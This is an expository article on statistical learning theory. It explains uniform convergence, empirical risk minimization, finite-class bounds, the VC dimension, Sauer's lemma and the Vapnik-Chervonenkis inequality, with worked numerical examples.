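# Uniform convergence as the basis of learnability, stated and implicit

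## Learning from a sample, and why checking one hypothesis is not enough

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of prediction from examples. Its central question is when a rule that fits the data already collected will also do well on new data. Most of its answers rely on uniform convergence, which means that, with high probability over the sample, the error measured on the sample is close to the true error for all candidate rules simultaneously. This is harder to prove than the same claim about a single rule. If the rule is chosen before anyone looks at the data, a standard inequality from probability theory shows that its sample error is close to its true error with high probability. That inequality does not cover a rule chosen because it fits the data, and nearly every rule in machine learning is chosen that way.

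### The learning problem

Suppose a program has to decide from weight and height alone whether a man is of "medium build". The example comes from *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, by Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, where a man is of medium build if he weighs between 150 and 185 pounds and is between 5'4" and 6'0" tall. The program is given the weights, heights and correct answers for a random sample of men, but not these four numbers, and it has to produce a rule for men outside the sample.

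An unknown probability distribution D generates pairs (x, y). In the example, x is a weight and a height, and y is the label, 1 for medium build and 0 otherwise. The sample S consists of m pairs drawn independently from D, and future cases come from the same D. The theory assumes nothing else about D, so weight and height may depend on each other in any way. A hypothesis h is a function from x to a label, and the hypothesis class H is the set of candidate hypotheses, fixed before the data arrive. In the example, H contains every rectangle in the weight–height plane with sides parallel to the axes, and each rectangle labels points inside it 1 and points outside it 0.

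A loss function scores each prediction. In classification, it usually assigns 0 to a correct label and 1 to a wrong one. The risk of a hypothesis h, L_D(h), is its expected loss under D. With this loss, the risk is the probability that h misclassifies a new man. The empirical risk, L_S(h), is the average loss on the sample, which here is the fraction of listed men that h gets wrong. The difference L_D(h) − L_S(h) is the generalization gap.

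The learner can compute the empirical risk L_S(h) of any hypothesis h, but not its risk L_D(h). An obvious approach, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), is to pick a hypothesis in H with the lowest empirical risk and hope that its risk is low too.

Without a restriction on H, a rule can fit the sample perfectly and still fail on new cases. One such rule answers yes for exactly the weight–height pairs that the sample lists as medium build, and no for all others. If weight and height vary continuously, a new man almost never matches a listed pair exactly, so the rule is wrong about almost every new man of medium build. *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory*, by Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi, gives a more extreme example, a function that agrees with every training label and gives the wrong answer everywhere else. Under mild conditions on the distribution, its empirical risk is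 0 and its risk is 1.

A learner's target depends on whether H contains a hypothesis with zero risk. If it does, the problem is realizable. The medium-build example is realizable because the true concept is itself a rectangle. Suppose instead that the labels come from a tailor who sometimes gives different answers for two men of identical weight and height. Then no function of weight and height can be right every time, and the sensible target is the lowest risk available in H. This is the agnostic case, which does not require any hypothesis in H to have zero risk.

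A class H is learnable if there are a learning rule A and a function m_H(ε, δ) such that, for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, every distribution D and every sample size m ≥ m_H(ε, δ), the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of S:

L_D(A(S)) ≤ min over h in H of L_D(h) + ε

In the realizable case, the condition covers only distributions for which some hypothesis in H is perfect, so the minimum error is zero. The sample complexity is the smallest function m_H that satisfies the condition. We need δ because a random sample may be unrepresentative (all the men on the list might happen to be very tall), and ε because even a good finite sample does not determine the exact edges of the rectangle.

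Blumer and colleagues show directly that the rectangles meet this definition in the realizable case. Their learner returns the smallest rectangle that encloses all the men marked medium build, which always lies inside the true one. If the true rectangle has probability below ε, the error is below ε too. Otherwise, we can mark off a strip along the inside of each of the true rectangle's four sides, just wide enough to have probability at least ε/4. If the sample contains a man in every strip, the returned rectangle reaches into all four, and the region it misses has probability below ε. The chance that a given strip contains none of the m men in the sample is at most (1 − ε/4)^m, so the chance that at least one of the four strips is empty is at most four times that. A sample of (4/ε) ln(4/δ) men brings this below δ. For an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence, 176 men are enough, whatever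 the distribution of weights and heights.

This proof depends on the shape of the rectangles. Blumer and colleagues remark that, even in two dimensions, it is not clear how to extend it to circles, half-planes or tilted rectangles. A general method has to start from something every class has, and the natural candidate is the relation between empirical risk and risk.

### One hypothesis, fixed in advance

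Let someone propose a particular rectangle before the sample exists. Its losses on the m men are then independent random numbers between 0 and 1, each with expectation L_D(h), and L_S(h) is their average. By the law of large numbers the average approaches the expectation as m grows. Hoeffding's inequality gives a rate for finite m:

P( |L_S(h) − L_D(h)| > ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the two risks differ by at most √(ln(2/δ) / 2m). For 1,000 men and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 0.043. If the proposed rectangle misclassifies 12% of the sample, its risk is estimated to be between roughly 8% and 16%, with 95% confidence in the procedure. The bound doesn't depend on D or the complexity of h, which is why a test on fresh data is a reliable check on a finished predictor.

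But learning requires more than checking a finished predictor. ERM uses S to choose its hypothesis ĥ, so the losses of ĥ on the sample are no longer independent, and the argument above fails. The loss of ĥ on the first man now depends on all the other men, since they helped to select ĥ. Worse, the selection favours hypotheses with low losses on these particular men, so the average of those losses tends to be below L_D(ĥ).

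The lookup rule illustrates this failure. If we fix any finite list of weight–height pairs before drawing the sample, Hoeffding's inequality holds for the rule "yes for the pairs on this list, no otherwise", so on a large sample the rule's empirical risk will almost certainly be close to its true risk. This guarantee does not cover a learner who copies the list from the sample, because the learner then chooses one of the few lists for which that sample is misleading.

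Bousquet and colleagues explain that each fixed hypothesis has its own set of good samples, on which the bound holds, and that this set has probability at least 1 − δ. The good sets can differ between hypotheses. For the observed sample, the bound may therefore hold for some members of H and fail for others, and we cannot tell which from the sample.

### A thousand coins

A coin-tossing example, which Abu-Mostafa uses in a lecture on learning theory, shows how fast this becomes a problem. Flip one fair coin ten times. The chance of ten heads is 1/1024, or about 0.1%. Now flip 1,000 fair coins ten times each. The chance that at least one of them shows ten heads is

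1 − (1023/1024)^1000 ≈ 62%

In terms of learning, each coin is a hypothesis, each flip is an example, and heads means a correct prediction. Every hypothesis has a risk of exactly one half, which is no better than guessing. ERM returns the coin with the most heads, and more than half the time that coin came up heads on every flip.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for each of the thousand coins. For a single coin flipped ten times, it bounds the chance of a gap of one half in either direction by 2e⁻⁵, about 1.3%, and the true figure is 0.2%. But over a thousand coins, these small chances add up to a large chance that at least one is misleading, and ERM tends to select such a coin because it minimizes error on the sample.

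With 20 flips per coin instead of ten, the chance that any of the thousand coins shows only heads falls to about 0.1%, roughly the same as for a single coin flipped ten times. So the risk of being misled depends on the number of hypotheses relative to the number of examples. With infinitely many independent coins, no finite number of flips per coin would make that risk small. There are infinitely many rectangles too, but they are far from independent. Two rectangles with nearly the same edges agree on nearly every man, so the same samples are misleading about both.

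### Uniform convergence, two-sided and one-sided

The learner needs a sample on which the loss of every hypothesis in the class is close to its true loss. A sample S is commonly called ε-representative (for example, in MIT's *Learnability and VC Dimension*) if |L_S(h) − L_D(h)| ≤ ε for every h in H. The class H has the uniform convergence property if there is a function m_UC(ε, δ) such that, for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, every distribution D and every m ≥ m_UC(ε, δ), a sample of size m drawn from D is ε-representative with probability at least 1 − δ.

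Set beside what Hoeffding's inequality provides, the definition differs only in where the words "for every h" stand:

- Hypothesis by hypothesis: for every h in H, P( |L_S(h) − L_D(h)| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.
- Uniformly: P( for every h in H, |L_S(h) − L_D(h)| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

In the first line, the hypothesis is fixed before the probability is taken, so each hypothesis may have its own bad samples. In the second, a single event of probability at least 1 − δ ensures that the inequality holds for every hypothesis in H at once. The coin example shows how much the two can differ. With ε = 0.4, a coin fails only if it gives ten heads or ten tails. Each coin passes with probability 99.8%, but all thousand pass together with probability only about 14%.

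The second line is what makes selection harmless. Since ĥ is a member of H, however the learner came to choose it,

L_D(ĥ) − L_S(ĥ) ≤ sup over h in H of ( L_D(h) − L_S(h) )

where "sup" denotes the supremum, the largest value or the limit of the largest values. The left-hand side involves a hypothesis that depends on the data in some complicated way. The right-hand side does not mention the learning rule at all. A bound on it covers ERM, any other method that returns a member of H, and an analyst who stares at the data all night and picks a hypothesis by feel. The price is that the bound also has to cover hypotheses no sensible learner would return, and much of the later criticism of uniform convergence starts there.

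The inequality has no absolute value in it. To rule out a hypothesis that looks much better than it is, one needs only the weaker, one-sided property:

P( for every h in H, L_D(h) − L_S(h) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here a hypothesis may look far worse on the sample than it is without breaking the condition. In the coin example with ε = 0.4, ten tails no longer count as a failure, and the chance of failure drops from 86% to the 62% computed above. Vapnik (1999), in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory*, calls this version "uniform one-sided convergence" and treats it as the basic one for the analysis of ERM. It is enough to give an upper bound on the risk of ĥ. Comparing ĥ with the best hypothesis in the class also requires that the best hypothesis not look much worse on the sample than it is. Hoeffding's inequality provides this, because the best hypothesis does not depend on the sample.

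### Where the idea came from

The first uniform result predates machine learning theory. In 1933 Valery Glivenko and Francesco Paolo Cantelli proved that, with probability one, the empirical distribution function converges uniformly to the true one. For the heights of men, this means that the fraction of the sample below a height a approaches the true probability for all values of a simultaneously. The class of events is very simple, with one half-line for each a.

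Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, working in Moscow, generalized from half-lines to arbitrary classes of events. They had drafted their results by July 1966, announced them in a three-page note in 1968 and published the proofs in 1971. Bottou (*In hindsight*, 2013) considers the note more revealing than the famous 1971 paper, because they had room only for what they thought essential. They kept the remark that a uniform law of large numbers "is necessary in the construction of learning algorithms".

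Vapnik and Chervonenkis's full paper, *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (1971), begins with Bernoulli's theorem that the relative frequency of one event converges to its probability. They note that many applications require judging a whole class of events from the same sample. They therefore study the largest difference between frequency and probability over the class, which they warn need not tend to zero even in very simple cases. They give a sufficient condition for convergence that does not depend on the distribution, and Glivenko's theorem follows from it as an example.

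A definition of learning with explicit tolerances came from computer science. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, considered classes of Boolean formulas and required a learning algorithm to succeed for every distribution over the positive examples. A single parameter h set both ε and δ to 1/h, so that with probability at least 1 − 1/h, the learned formula had to miss at most a fraction 1/h of the positive cases. Valiant noted that two separate parameters would be more precise. He also required the algorithm to run in polynomial time, which the definition of learnability above does not.

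Blumer and colleagues joined the two lines of work in a 1986 conference paper and a full-length 1989 version. They extended Valiant's model from Boolean formulas to regions of Euclidean space and treated the number of examples separately from the running time. Using methods from Vapnik and Chervonenkis, they proved that in the realizable case, under a mild technical condition, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way.

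## How uniform convergence turns a good fit into a guarantee

ERM returns a hypothesis ĥ that fits the sample at least as well as any other in H, but the goal is low risk on new cases. If the sample is ε-representative, three short inequalities lead from the good fit to the low risk.

### Three inequalities

Let h* be a hypothesis with the lowest risk in H. (If no hypothesis attains the lowest value, one that comes arbitrarily close will do.) The learner never finds out which hypothesis this is, and h* appears only in the proof. The excess risk, L_D(ĥ) − L_D(h*), measures what the learner loses by having a sample and not D itself. On an ε-representative sample:

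1. L_D(ĥ) ≤ L_S(ĥ) + ε, because the risk of ĥ is near its empirical risk.
2. L_S(ĥ) ≤ L_S(h*), because ĥ has the lowest empirical risk in the class.
3. L_S(h*) ≤ L_D(h*) + ε, because the empirical risk of h* is near its risk.

Chaining them gives

L_D(ĥ) ≤ L_D(h*) + 2ε

Suppose the tailor labels men inconsistently, and the best rectangle disagrees with him about 10% of men. On an ε-representative sample with ε = 0.05, that rectangle gets at most 15% of the sample wrong. The rectangle that ERM returns does no worse on the sample, so it also gets at most 15% wrong there, and its risk is at most 20%. The full ten-point loss can occur if the best rectangle looks five points worse on the sample than it is, and a rectangle with a risk of 20% looks five points better. Both then get 15% of the sample wrong, and ERM may return either. This can happen on an ε-representative sample, so the factor of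 2 can't be reduced without further assumptions.

A class with the uniform convergence property is therefore learnable, and ERM learns it. A sample that is representative to within ε/2 is enough for an excess risk of at most ε, so m_H(ε, δ) ≤ m_UC(ε/2, δ). Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) state the same result in *Statistical Learning Theory* as a bound on the probability that the excess risk reaches ε, which is at most the probability that the largest gap in the class reaches ε/2.

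The same inequalities give the learner something to compute after training. The second and third imply that L_D(h*) is at least L_S(ĥ) − ε, and the first puts L_D(ĥ) at no more than L_S(ĥ) + ε. So

L_S(ĥ) − ε ≤ L_D(h*) ≤ L_D(ĥ) ≤ L_S(ĥ) + ε

If the training error is 15%, the learner can conclude, with the stated confidence, that the chosen rectangle errs on at most 20% of new men and that every rectangle errs on at least 10%.

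Many learning algorithms do not find the exact minimizer. If an algorithm returns a hypothesis whose empirical risk is within η of the minimum, the second inequality gains a term η, so the excess risk is at most 2ε + η. The first inequality does not change, since it holds for every member of the class. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf count this as a strength of such bounds.

### What each inequality needs

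The three steps make very different demands on the sample. The second makes none, because it holds by the definition of ERM.

The first is the difficult one, because ĥ depends on the sample and so requires a bound that holds over the whole class. The one-sided property is enough, since we only need to rule out that ĥ performs much better on the sample than it does in general.

The third needs only Hoeffding's inequality for h*. The learner doesn't know h*, but that makes no difference, because a different sample would have left it the same. Here too one direction is enough:

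P( L_S(h*) − L_D(h*) > ε ) ≤ exp(−2mε²)

The usual two-sided definition also requires that no other hypothesis have a sample error much higher than its true error, but the proof never uses this. If a mediocre rectangle happens to have a very high sample error, ERM doesn't choose it, and the guarantee still holds. Even a good rectangle can have a very high sample error, as long as h* does not.

The unused half of uniform convergence can fail completely while ERM works perfectly. Suppose H contains a lookup rule for every finite list of weight–height pairs, weight and height vary continuously, and nobody in the population is of medium build. A new man matches a listed pair with probability 0, so every rule in H has a risk of 0. Yet the rule that lists the whole sample is wrong about every man in it, so its empirical risk is 1. Two-sided uniform convergence therefore fails on every sample, however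 large, but the one-sided version holds with ε = 0, and ERM returns a rule with zero risk.

This example bears on the converse question, whether ERM can succeed only when uniform convergence holds. According to what Vapnik calls the Key Theorem, ERM is consistent (its risk approaches the lowest in the class as the sample grows) exactly when one-sided uniform convergence holds. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010), in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, add that the equivalence needs a stricter definition of consistency, which Vapnik introduced to exclude trivial cases. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf state the theorem with two-sided uniform convergence instead, but the lookup rules show that this condition is too strong for a single distribution.

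In binary classification, the one-sided and two-sided properties are equivalent if they must hold for every distribution. Swapping all the labels turns each loss of 0 into 1 and each loss of 1 into 0, so a hypothesis whose empirical risk was above its risk by some amount now has an empirical risk below its risk by the same amount. Applying the one-sided property to both D and D with its labels swapped therefore gives the two-sided property for D, with at most twice the probability of failure. In the lookup example, swapping the labels produces a population in which every man is of medium build. There the rule that lists the sample has an empirical risk of 0 and a risk of 1, so the one-sided property fails too.

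### Finite classes

Every finite class has the uniform convergence property if the loss lies between 0 and 1. The proof takes two steps.

The first step is to bound the probability that a sample is misleading about one fixed hypothesis h, meaning that the empirical risk of h on the sample differs from the risk of h by more than ε. By Hoeffding's inequality, this probability is at most 2 exp(−2mε²).

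A sample fails to be ε-representative exactly when it is misleading about at least one hypothesis in H. The second step applies the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. There are |H| events, one for each hypothesis, so

P( for some h in H, |L_S(h) − L_D(h)| > ε ) ≤ 2|H| exp(−2mε²)

The right-hand side is at most δ as soon as

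m ≥ ln(2|H|/δ) / (2ε²)

Hoeffding's inequality holds for every D, so this sample size works for every D, as the definition requires. The argument does not assume that any hypothesis in H is perfect, so it covers the agnostic case. When one is perfect, a different argument needs fewer examples. For a loss that ranges over an interval [a, b], the sample size grows by a factor of (b − a)².

The union bound doesn't require the events to be independent, so it applies even though all the hypotheses are tested on the same sample. If two events overlap, the sum counts the overlap twice and is too high. When each of the thousand coins is flipped ten times, the chances of ten heads add up to 1000/1024, or 98%, but the true probability that some coin shows only heads is 62%. With 20 flips each, the sum is 0.0954% and the true probability is 0.0953%. So for independent coins, the union bound is crude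 when failure is likely but almost exact when failure is rare, which is the only case where a guarantee is of interest.

Solving for ε instead of m shows what the step from one hypothesis to many costs. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in H satisfies

|L_S(h) − L_D(h)| ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2m )

For a single hypothesis fixed in advance, the bound was the same without the term ln|H|.

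A proof that asks only for what the three inequalities use does slightly better. Sutherland (2025), in *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*, divides the permitted failure probability δ into |H| + 1 equal parts. One part goes to each hypothesis, to cover the chance that it looks much better than it is, and the last goes to the chance that h* looks much worse than it is. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk is then at most

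√( (2/m) ln((|H| + 1)/δ) )

The two-sided route gives the same expression with 2|H| in place of |H| + 1. This at most doubles the quantity inside the logarithm, which helps explain why textbooks rarely avoid the two-sided requirement.

### A million hypotheses

Suppose that H contains one million hypotheses, and the learner wants ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. Then

m ≥ ln(2 × 1,000,000 / 0.01) / (2 × 0.05²) = 19.114 / 0.005 ≈ 3,823

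With 3,823 examples, the probability is at least 99% that the empirical risk of every one of the million hypotheses is within 0.05 of its risk. When this holds, ERM has an excess risk of at most 0.1. Sutherland's version needs 3,685 examples for the same guarantee on the excess risk.

The sample size hardly reacts to the size of the class. For the same ε and δ:

| Hypotheses in H | Examples sufficient |
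|---|---|
| 1 | 1,060 |
| 1,000 | 2,442 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,823 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 5,205 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 6,586 |

Each thousandfold increase in the size of the class adds about 1,382 examples to the requirement, so going from a million hypotheses to a billion raises it by 36%. Greater precision has a much larger effect, since halving ε to 0.025 quadruples the requirement for a million hypotheses, to 15,292 examples.

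The rectangles for medium build form a finite class if their edges must lie on whole pounds and whole inches. With weights from 100 to 300 pounds and heights from 4'10" to 6'10", there are 20,301 ways to choose the two weight limits and 325 ways to choose the two height limits, or about 6.6 million rectangles. For an excess risk of at most 10% with 95% confidence, the formula gives a sample size of 3,879 men. The direct proof for rectangles needed only 176, but it assumed that the true labels come from a rectangle, and it used the rectangle's shape. The finite-class argument also covers the inconsistent tailor, and because it depends on the number of rectangles but not their shape, it would work equally well for 6.6 million circles.

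Specifying the edges in tenths of a pound and tenths of an inch makes the class almost 9,000 times larger, but the learner needs only about 1,800 more men. The units can always be made finer, however, and for rectangles with arbitrary real edges, ln|H| is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

Every class used in practice is finite, because a computer stores each hypothesis in a limited number of bits. The logarithm of the class's size is small for a billion hypotheses, but it is enormous for a modern network because the network has so many parameters. Sutherland calculates the bound for an image-recognition network that takes up 100 megabytes. That is 800 million bits, so there are at most 2^800,000,000 such networks, and the natural logarithm of this number is about 554 million. To guarantee an excess risk of at most 20% with a probability of only 50%, the bound requires about 28 billion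 examples.

The bound shows that 28 billion examples are enough, but the network may need fewer. Sutherland traces the excess to the union bound, which doesn't use any structure in H. If two networks differ by 0.00001 in one parameter, their errors are almost the same, yet the sum includes a full term for each.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee compares ĥ with the best hypothesis in H, which may itself be poor. Suppose H contains a single rule, that every man is of medium build. Its excess risk is zero whatever the sample, and 1,060 examples are enough to estimate its risk to within five percentage points with 99% confidence. The rule may still be wrong about nine men in ten. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, explain that uniform convergence protects against overfitting, where the error is much higher on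 new data than on the sample, but not against underfitting, where the error on the sample is already high. Uniform convergence also does not determine which small class the learner should choose.

The learner can detect underfitting, because L_S(ĥ) − ε is a lower bound on the best risk in the class. A larger class may fix this, but it loosens the bound. With 3,823 examples, going from a million hypotheses to a billion raises the guaranteed limit on the excess risk from 10% to 11.7%. Judged by the guarantee alone, the larger class is worth using if its best hypothesis has a risk more than 1.7 percentage points lower. The learner has to choose the class before seeing the data. Someone who tries the small class, dislikes the result and moves on to the large one with the same sample has in effect searched both, so the bound must cover every hypothesis in either class.

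The argument also assumes that the learner can find ĥ. With a million hypotheses and 3,823 examples, a computer can try them all in about 3.8 billion evaluations of the loss. But the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of |H|, while the time for an exhaustive search grows with |H|, so searching 2^800,000,000 networks is infeasible whatever the sample size. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explicitly set computation aside and ask only whether the sample contains enough information. If the learner settles for a hypothesis found by a practical algorithm, the first inequality still gives an upper limit on that hypothesis's risk. But the guarantee relative to h* weakens with η, the distance from the minimum, which the learner may have no way to compute.

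## Infinite classes and the VC dimension

The finite-class bound fails for rectangles with arbitrary real edges because the union bound adds an equal term for each of infinitely many rectangles. Yet the direct proof showed that 176 men are enough in the realizable case. In *Learning with Infinite Hypothesis Sets*, Mohri suggests projecting an infinite class onto finite samples to make the problem finite. Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced this approach, replacing the number of hypotheses with the number of ways the hypotheses can label finitely many points.

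### The growth function

Two rectangles that contain the same men from the sample label the whole sample identically, however much their edges differ. On m points, each hypothesis produces a list of m zeros and ones, called a labeling. There are at most 2^m labelings, even if H is infinite. The growth function Π(m) is the largest number of different labelings that H produces on any set of m points. Van Erven (2026) writes in *Machine Learning Theory 2026 Lecture 5* that it counts the "truly different hypotheses" when only m inputs are observed.

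A threshold rule calls a man tall if his height is at least a. The labels it gives to m different heights depend only on how many of them are at least a, so threshold rules produce m + 1 labelings. An interval rule labels a height 1 if it lies between two limits and 0 otherwise. The heights labeled 1 are either a consecutive run in sorted order or none at all, which gives m(m + 1)/2 + 1 labelings. On ten heights, thresholds produce 11 labelings and intervals 56, out of 1,024 possible. The open subsets of the segment from 0 to 1, an example given by Vapnik and Chervonenkis, produce all 2^m labelings for every m.

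### Shattering and the VC dimension

A class shatters a set of points if it produces every possible labeling of them. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinity if it shatters arbitrarily large sets. Proving that the dimension is d requires finding one set of d points that the class shatters and showing that the class shatters no set of d + 1 points.

The class of thresholds has VC dimension 1. Moving the threshold can give a single height either label, but with two heights, no threshold labels the smaller one 1 and the larger one 0.

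Intervals have VC dimension 2. An interval can contain both of two heights, either one alone, or neither. With three heights, no interval contains the outer two and leaves out the middle one.

The class of axis-aligned rectangles in the plane has VC dimension 4. It shatters four points arranged in a diamond, at the top, bottom, left and right, because the smallest rectangle around any subset of them leaves out the others. Any five points include a leftmost, a rightmost, a highest and a lowest point. These are at most four distinct points, and every rectangle that contains them contains all five. No rectangle can therefore label these points 1 and a remaining point 0, so the class shatters no set of five points.

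**Half-spaces in n dimensions have VC dimension n + 1.** A half-space labels x as 1 when w·x + b ≥ 0, with weights w and offset b. Sutherland (2025), in *Growth Functions and VC Dimension*, shows that half-spaces shatter the set containing the origin and the n unit vectors. Each weight is +1 or −1, depending on the label wanted at the corresponding unit vector, and b is +½ or −½, depending on the label wanted at the origin. The offset is too small to change the sign at any unit vector.

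For the upper bound, take any n + 2 points x_i. Some coefficients α_i, not all zero, satisfy Σα_i x_i = 0 and Σα_i = 0, because these conditions are n + 1 linear equations in n + 2 unknowns. If we move the negative terms to the other side and rescale, some weighted average of the points with positive coefficients equals some weighted average of the points with negative coefficients. A half-space that contains the first group must contain this average, while one that leaves out the second group must leave it out. No half-space can therefore contain the first group and leave out the second, so that labeling is always missing.

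Half-planes in the weight–height plane therefore have VC dimension 3. They can't shatter three men whose points lie on a straight line, but this does not lower the dimension, since one shattered set of three is enough.

Circles also have dimension 3. A circle labels the points inside it 1, and circles can shatter the corners of an equilateral triangle. If one circle contains group A but not group B, and another contains B but not A, subtracting one circle's equation from the other cancels the quadratic terms and leaves a line that separates A from B. By the argument for half-planes, any four points can be divided into two groups that no line separates, so circles can't shatter four points.

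### Why the number of parameters misleads

In all these examples the dimension equals the number of adjustable parameters (one limit, two limits, four edges, n weights and an offset, or a centre and a radius), but this is not true in general. The classifiers that label a number x as 1 when sin(tx) > 0 have only one parameter, t, yet they shatter as many of the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on as we like.

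To produce a given labeling of the points 10⁻¹, ..., 10⁻ᵐ, we start with 1, add 10ⁱ for each point 10⁻ⁱ labeled 0, and multiply the total by π to get t. For the labels 0, 1, 0 on the first three points, t = π(1 + 10 + 1000) = 1011π. The values of tx are 101.1π, 10.11π and 1.011π. Subtracting whole multiples of 2π leaves 1.1π, 0.11π and 1.011π, whose sines are negative, positive and negative, as required.

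The construction works for any number of points. At point j, the larger powers of ten contribute multiples of 2π, and the smaller powers and the initial 1 contribute a positive amount less than π. The term for j, if present, adds π and reverses the sign. The digits of t encode all the labels, and a real number can have any number of digits, so the VC dimension is infinite.

A class can also have many parameters but a small VC dimension. A rule that multiplies a man's weight by 1,000 adjustable factors and compares the result with an adjustable limit has 1,001 parameters. Only the product of the factors matters, so these rules are half-lines in either direction, and their VC dimension is 2.

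### Sauer's lemma

A class of dimension d produces all 2^m labelings on some set of m points as long as m is at most d. Beyond that, some labeling is missing from every set of m points, but the definition doesn't say how many are. Sauer's lemma shows that most of them must be:

Π(m) ≤ C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + ... + C(m, d)

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of m. For m ≥ d, the right-hand side is at most (em/d)^d, a polynomial in m. With d = 3 and 100 points, the limit is 166,751 labelings, out of about 10³⁰ conceivable ones.

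Sutherland derives the lemma from Pajor's stronger claim that the number of labelings H produces on a finite set is at most the number of subsets of that set that H shatters, including the empty set. No shattered subset has more than d points, and the sum above is the number of subsets with at most d points, so the lemma follows.

The proof is by induction on the number of labelings. If there is only one, the claim holds because H shatters the empty set. If there are more, the hypotheses disagree on some point x. H₁ contains the hypotheses that label x as 1, and H₀ contains those that label it as 0. The two parts have no labeling in common, and each produces fewer labelings than H, so the claim holds for each by induction. The number of labelings of H is therefore at most the number of subsets that H₁ shatters plus the number that H₀ shatters.

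This total counts a subset T twice if both parts shatter it. In that case H also shatters T ∪ {x}, because H₁ provides the labelings in which x gets 1 and H₀ provides the others. Neither part shatters T ∪ {x} alone, because all the hypotheses in a part give x the same label. So for every subset counted twice, H shatters another subset that the total left out, and the claim holds for H.

Thresholds and intervals meet Sauer's limit exactly, so it can't be lowered in general. The limit is loose for half-planes, which produce at most m² − m + 2 labelings, while the limit grows like m³/6.

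Several people found the lemma independently. Anthony and Bartlett (2009), in *Neural Network Learning*, trace the question to Erdős in 1970 and credit Sauer, Shelah, and Vapnik and Chervonenkis with the answer. Vapnik and Chervonenkis stated a version without proof in their 1968 note, and their 1971 paper proves that the growth function is either 2^m for every m or at most m^(d+1) + 1. The exponent is one higher than in Sauer's bound, which Bottou reports is optimal. Sauer told Bottou a story, apparently heard from Weiss, that Shelah had asked Perles for a proof, Perles supplied one, both forgot about it, and Shelah asked again.

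### The 1971 theorem

The growth function alone does not repair the union bound. Two rectangles with the same labels on the sample have the same empirical risk, but their risks can differ, because risk depends on men outside the sample. A single labeling can therefore belong to infinitely many hypotheses with different generalization gaps. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this by removing the risk from the problem. Their theorem states that, for every distribution D,

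P( for some h in H, |L_S(h) − L_D(h)| > ε ) ≤ 4 Π(2m) exp(−mε²/8)

Anthony and Bartlett give the proof in a simplified form with four steps.

**Compare with a second sample.** Imagine another sample S′ of m examples from D. Nobody collects it, and it appears only in the proof. Suppose S is misleading about some hypothesis h, so that L_S(h) and L_D(h) differ by more than ε. The choice of h depends on S but not on S′, so S′ is a fresh test of h. By Chebyshev's inequality, L_S′(h) is within ε/2 of L_D(h) with probability at least ½, provided that m ≥ 2/ε². When this happens, the two empirical risks differ by more than ε/2. Hence

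P( some |L_S(h) − L_D(h)| > ε ) ≤ 2 P( some |L_S(h) − L_S′(h)| > ε/2 )

This step is called symmetrization. The right-hand side involves only errors on 2m points, so hypotheses that assign the same labels to those points are now interchangeable.

**We swap paired points at random.** We pair each example in S with the example in the same position in S′. All 2m examples are drawn independently from D, so swapping the members of a pair does not change the probability of any event. We can therefore draw the 2m examples first and then toss a fair coin for each pair to decide which member goes into S.

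With the 2m points fixed, only the coin flips are random. For a fixed hypothesis h, a pair contributes nothing to L_S(h) − L_S′(h) if h is right about both members or wrong about both. Otherwise it contributes +1/m or −1/m with equal probability. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to these random signs, shows that the difference exceeds ε/2 in absolute value with probability at most 2 exp(−mε²/8).

On the 2m fixed points, H produces at most Π(2m) labelings. Hypotheses with the same labeling have the same difference however the coins fall, so the union bound needs only one term per labeling. The probability that any hypothesis shows a difference above ε/2 is therefore at most 2 Π(2m) exp(−mε²/8). This holds for any 2m points, and so for any D. Multiplying by the factor of 2 from the first step gives the final bound, 4 Π(2m) exp(−mε²/8). If m is below 2/ε², this bound exceeds 1 and is trivially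 true.

The order of the steps is essential. The list of labelings depends on the points, so it is fixed only once the points are. Hoeffding's inequality requires a hypothesis chosen before the randomness, and this condition holds because the coin tosses are independent of the list.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis's original proof used all (2m)! rearrangements of the double sample instead of swaps within pairs. They left out one estimate, describing it as "a simple but long computation". Lin and Abu-Mostafa (2008) supply that estimate in *Proof of the VC Inequality* and call the final union bound "a gross over-estimate".

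If d is finite, Sauer's lemma bounds Π(2m) by a polynomial in m, which the exponential factor eventually outweighs. Every class of finite VC dimension therefore has the uniform convergence property, and ERM learns it, so circles and half-planes don't each need a new geometric argument. Vapnik and Chervonenkis assume that the largest gap over the class is measurable, which can fail for contrived classes. If d is infinite, Π(2m) is 4^m, and the bound stays above 1 for every m. No better proof could establish learnability in this case, because classes of infinite VC dimension are not learnable.

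### A worked example: half-planes

Suppose that H contains all half-planes, and the learner wants ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The bound must fall to 0.05, with d = 3 in Sauer's lemma:

| Examples m | Limit on labelings of 2m points | Bound on the probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10¹² | 20 million |
| 20,000 | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 593 |
| 30,000 | 3.6 × 10¹³ | 0.007 |
| 40,000 | 8.5 × 10¹³ | 0.00000007 |

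The bounds in the first two rows exceed 1, so they guarantee nothing. The bound falls to 0.05 at about 28,300 examples, or about 29,600 with the simpler expression (2em/d)^d. Using the exact number of labelings for half-planes reduces the requirement to about 20,500. For a single half-plane fixed in advance, 185 examples are enough.

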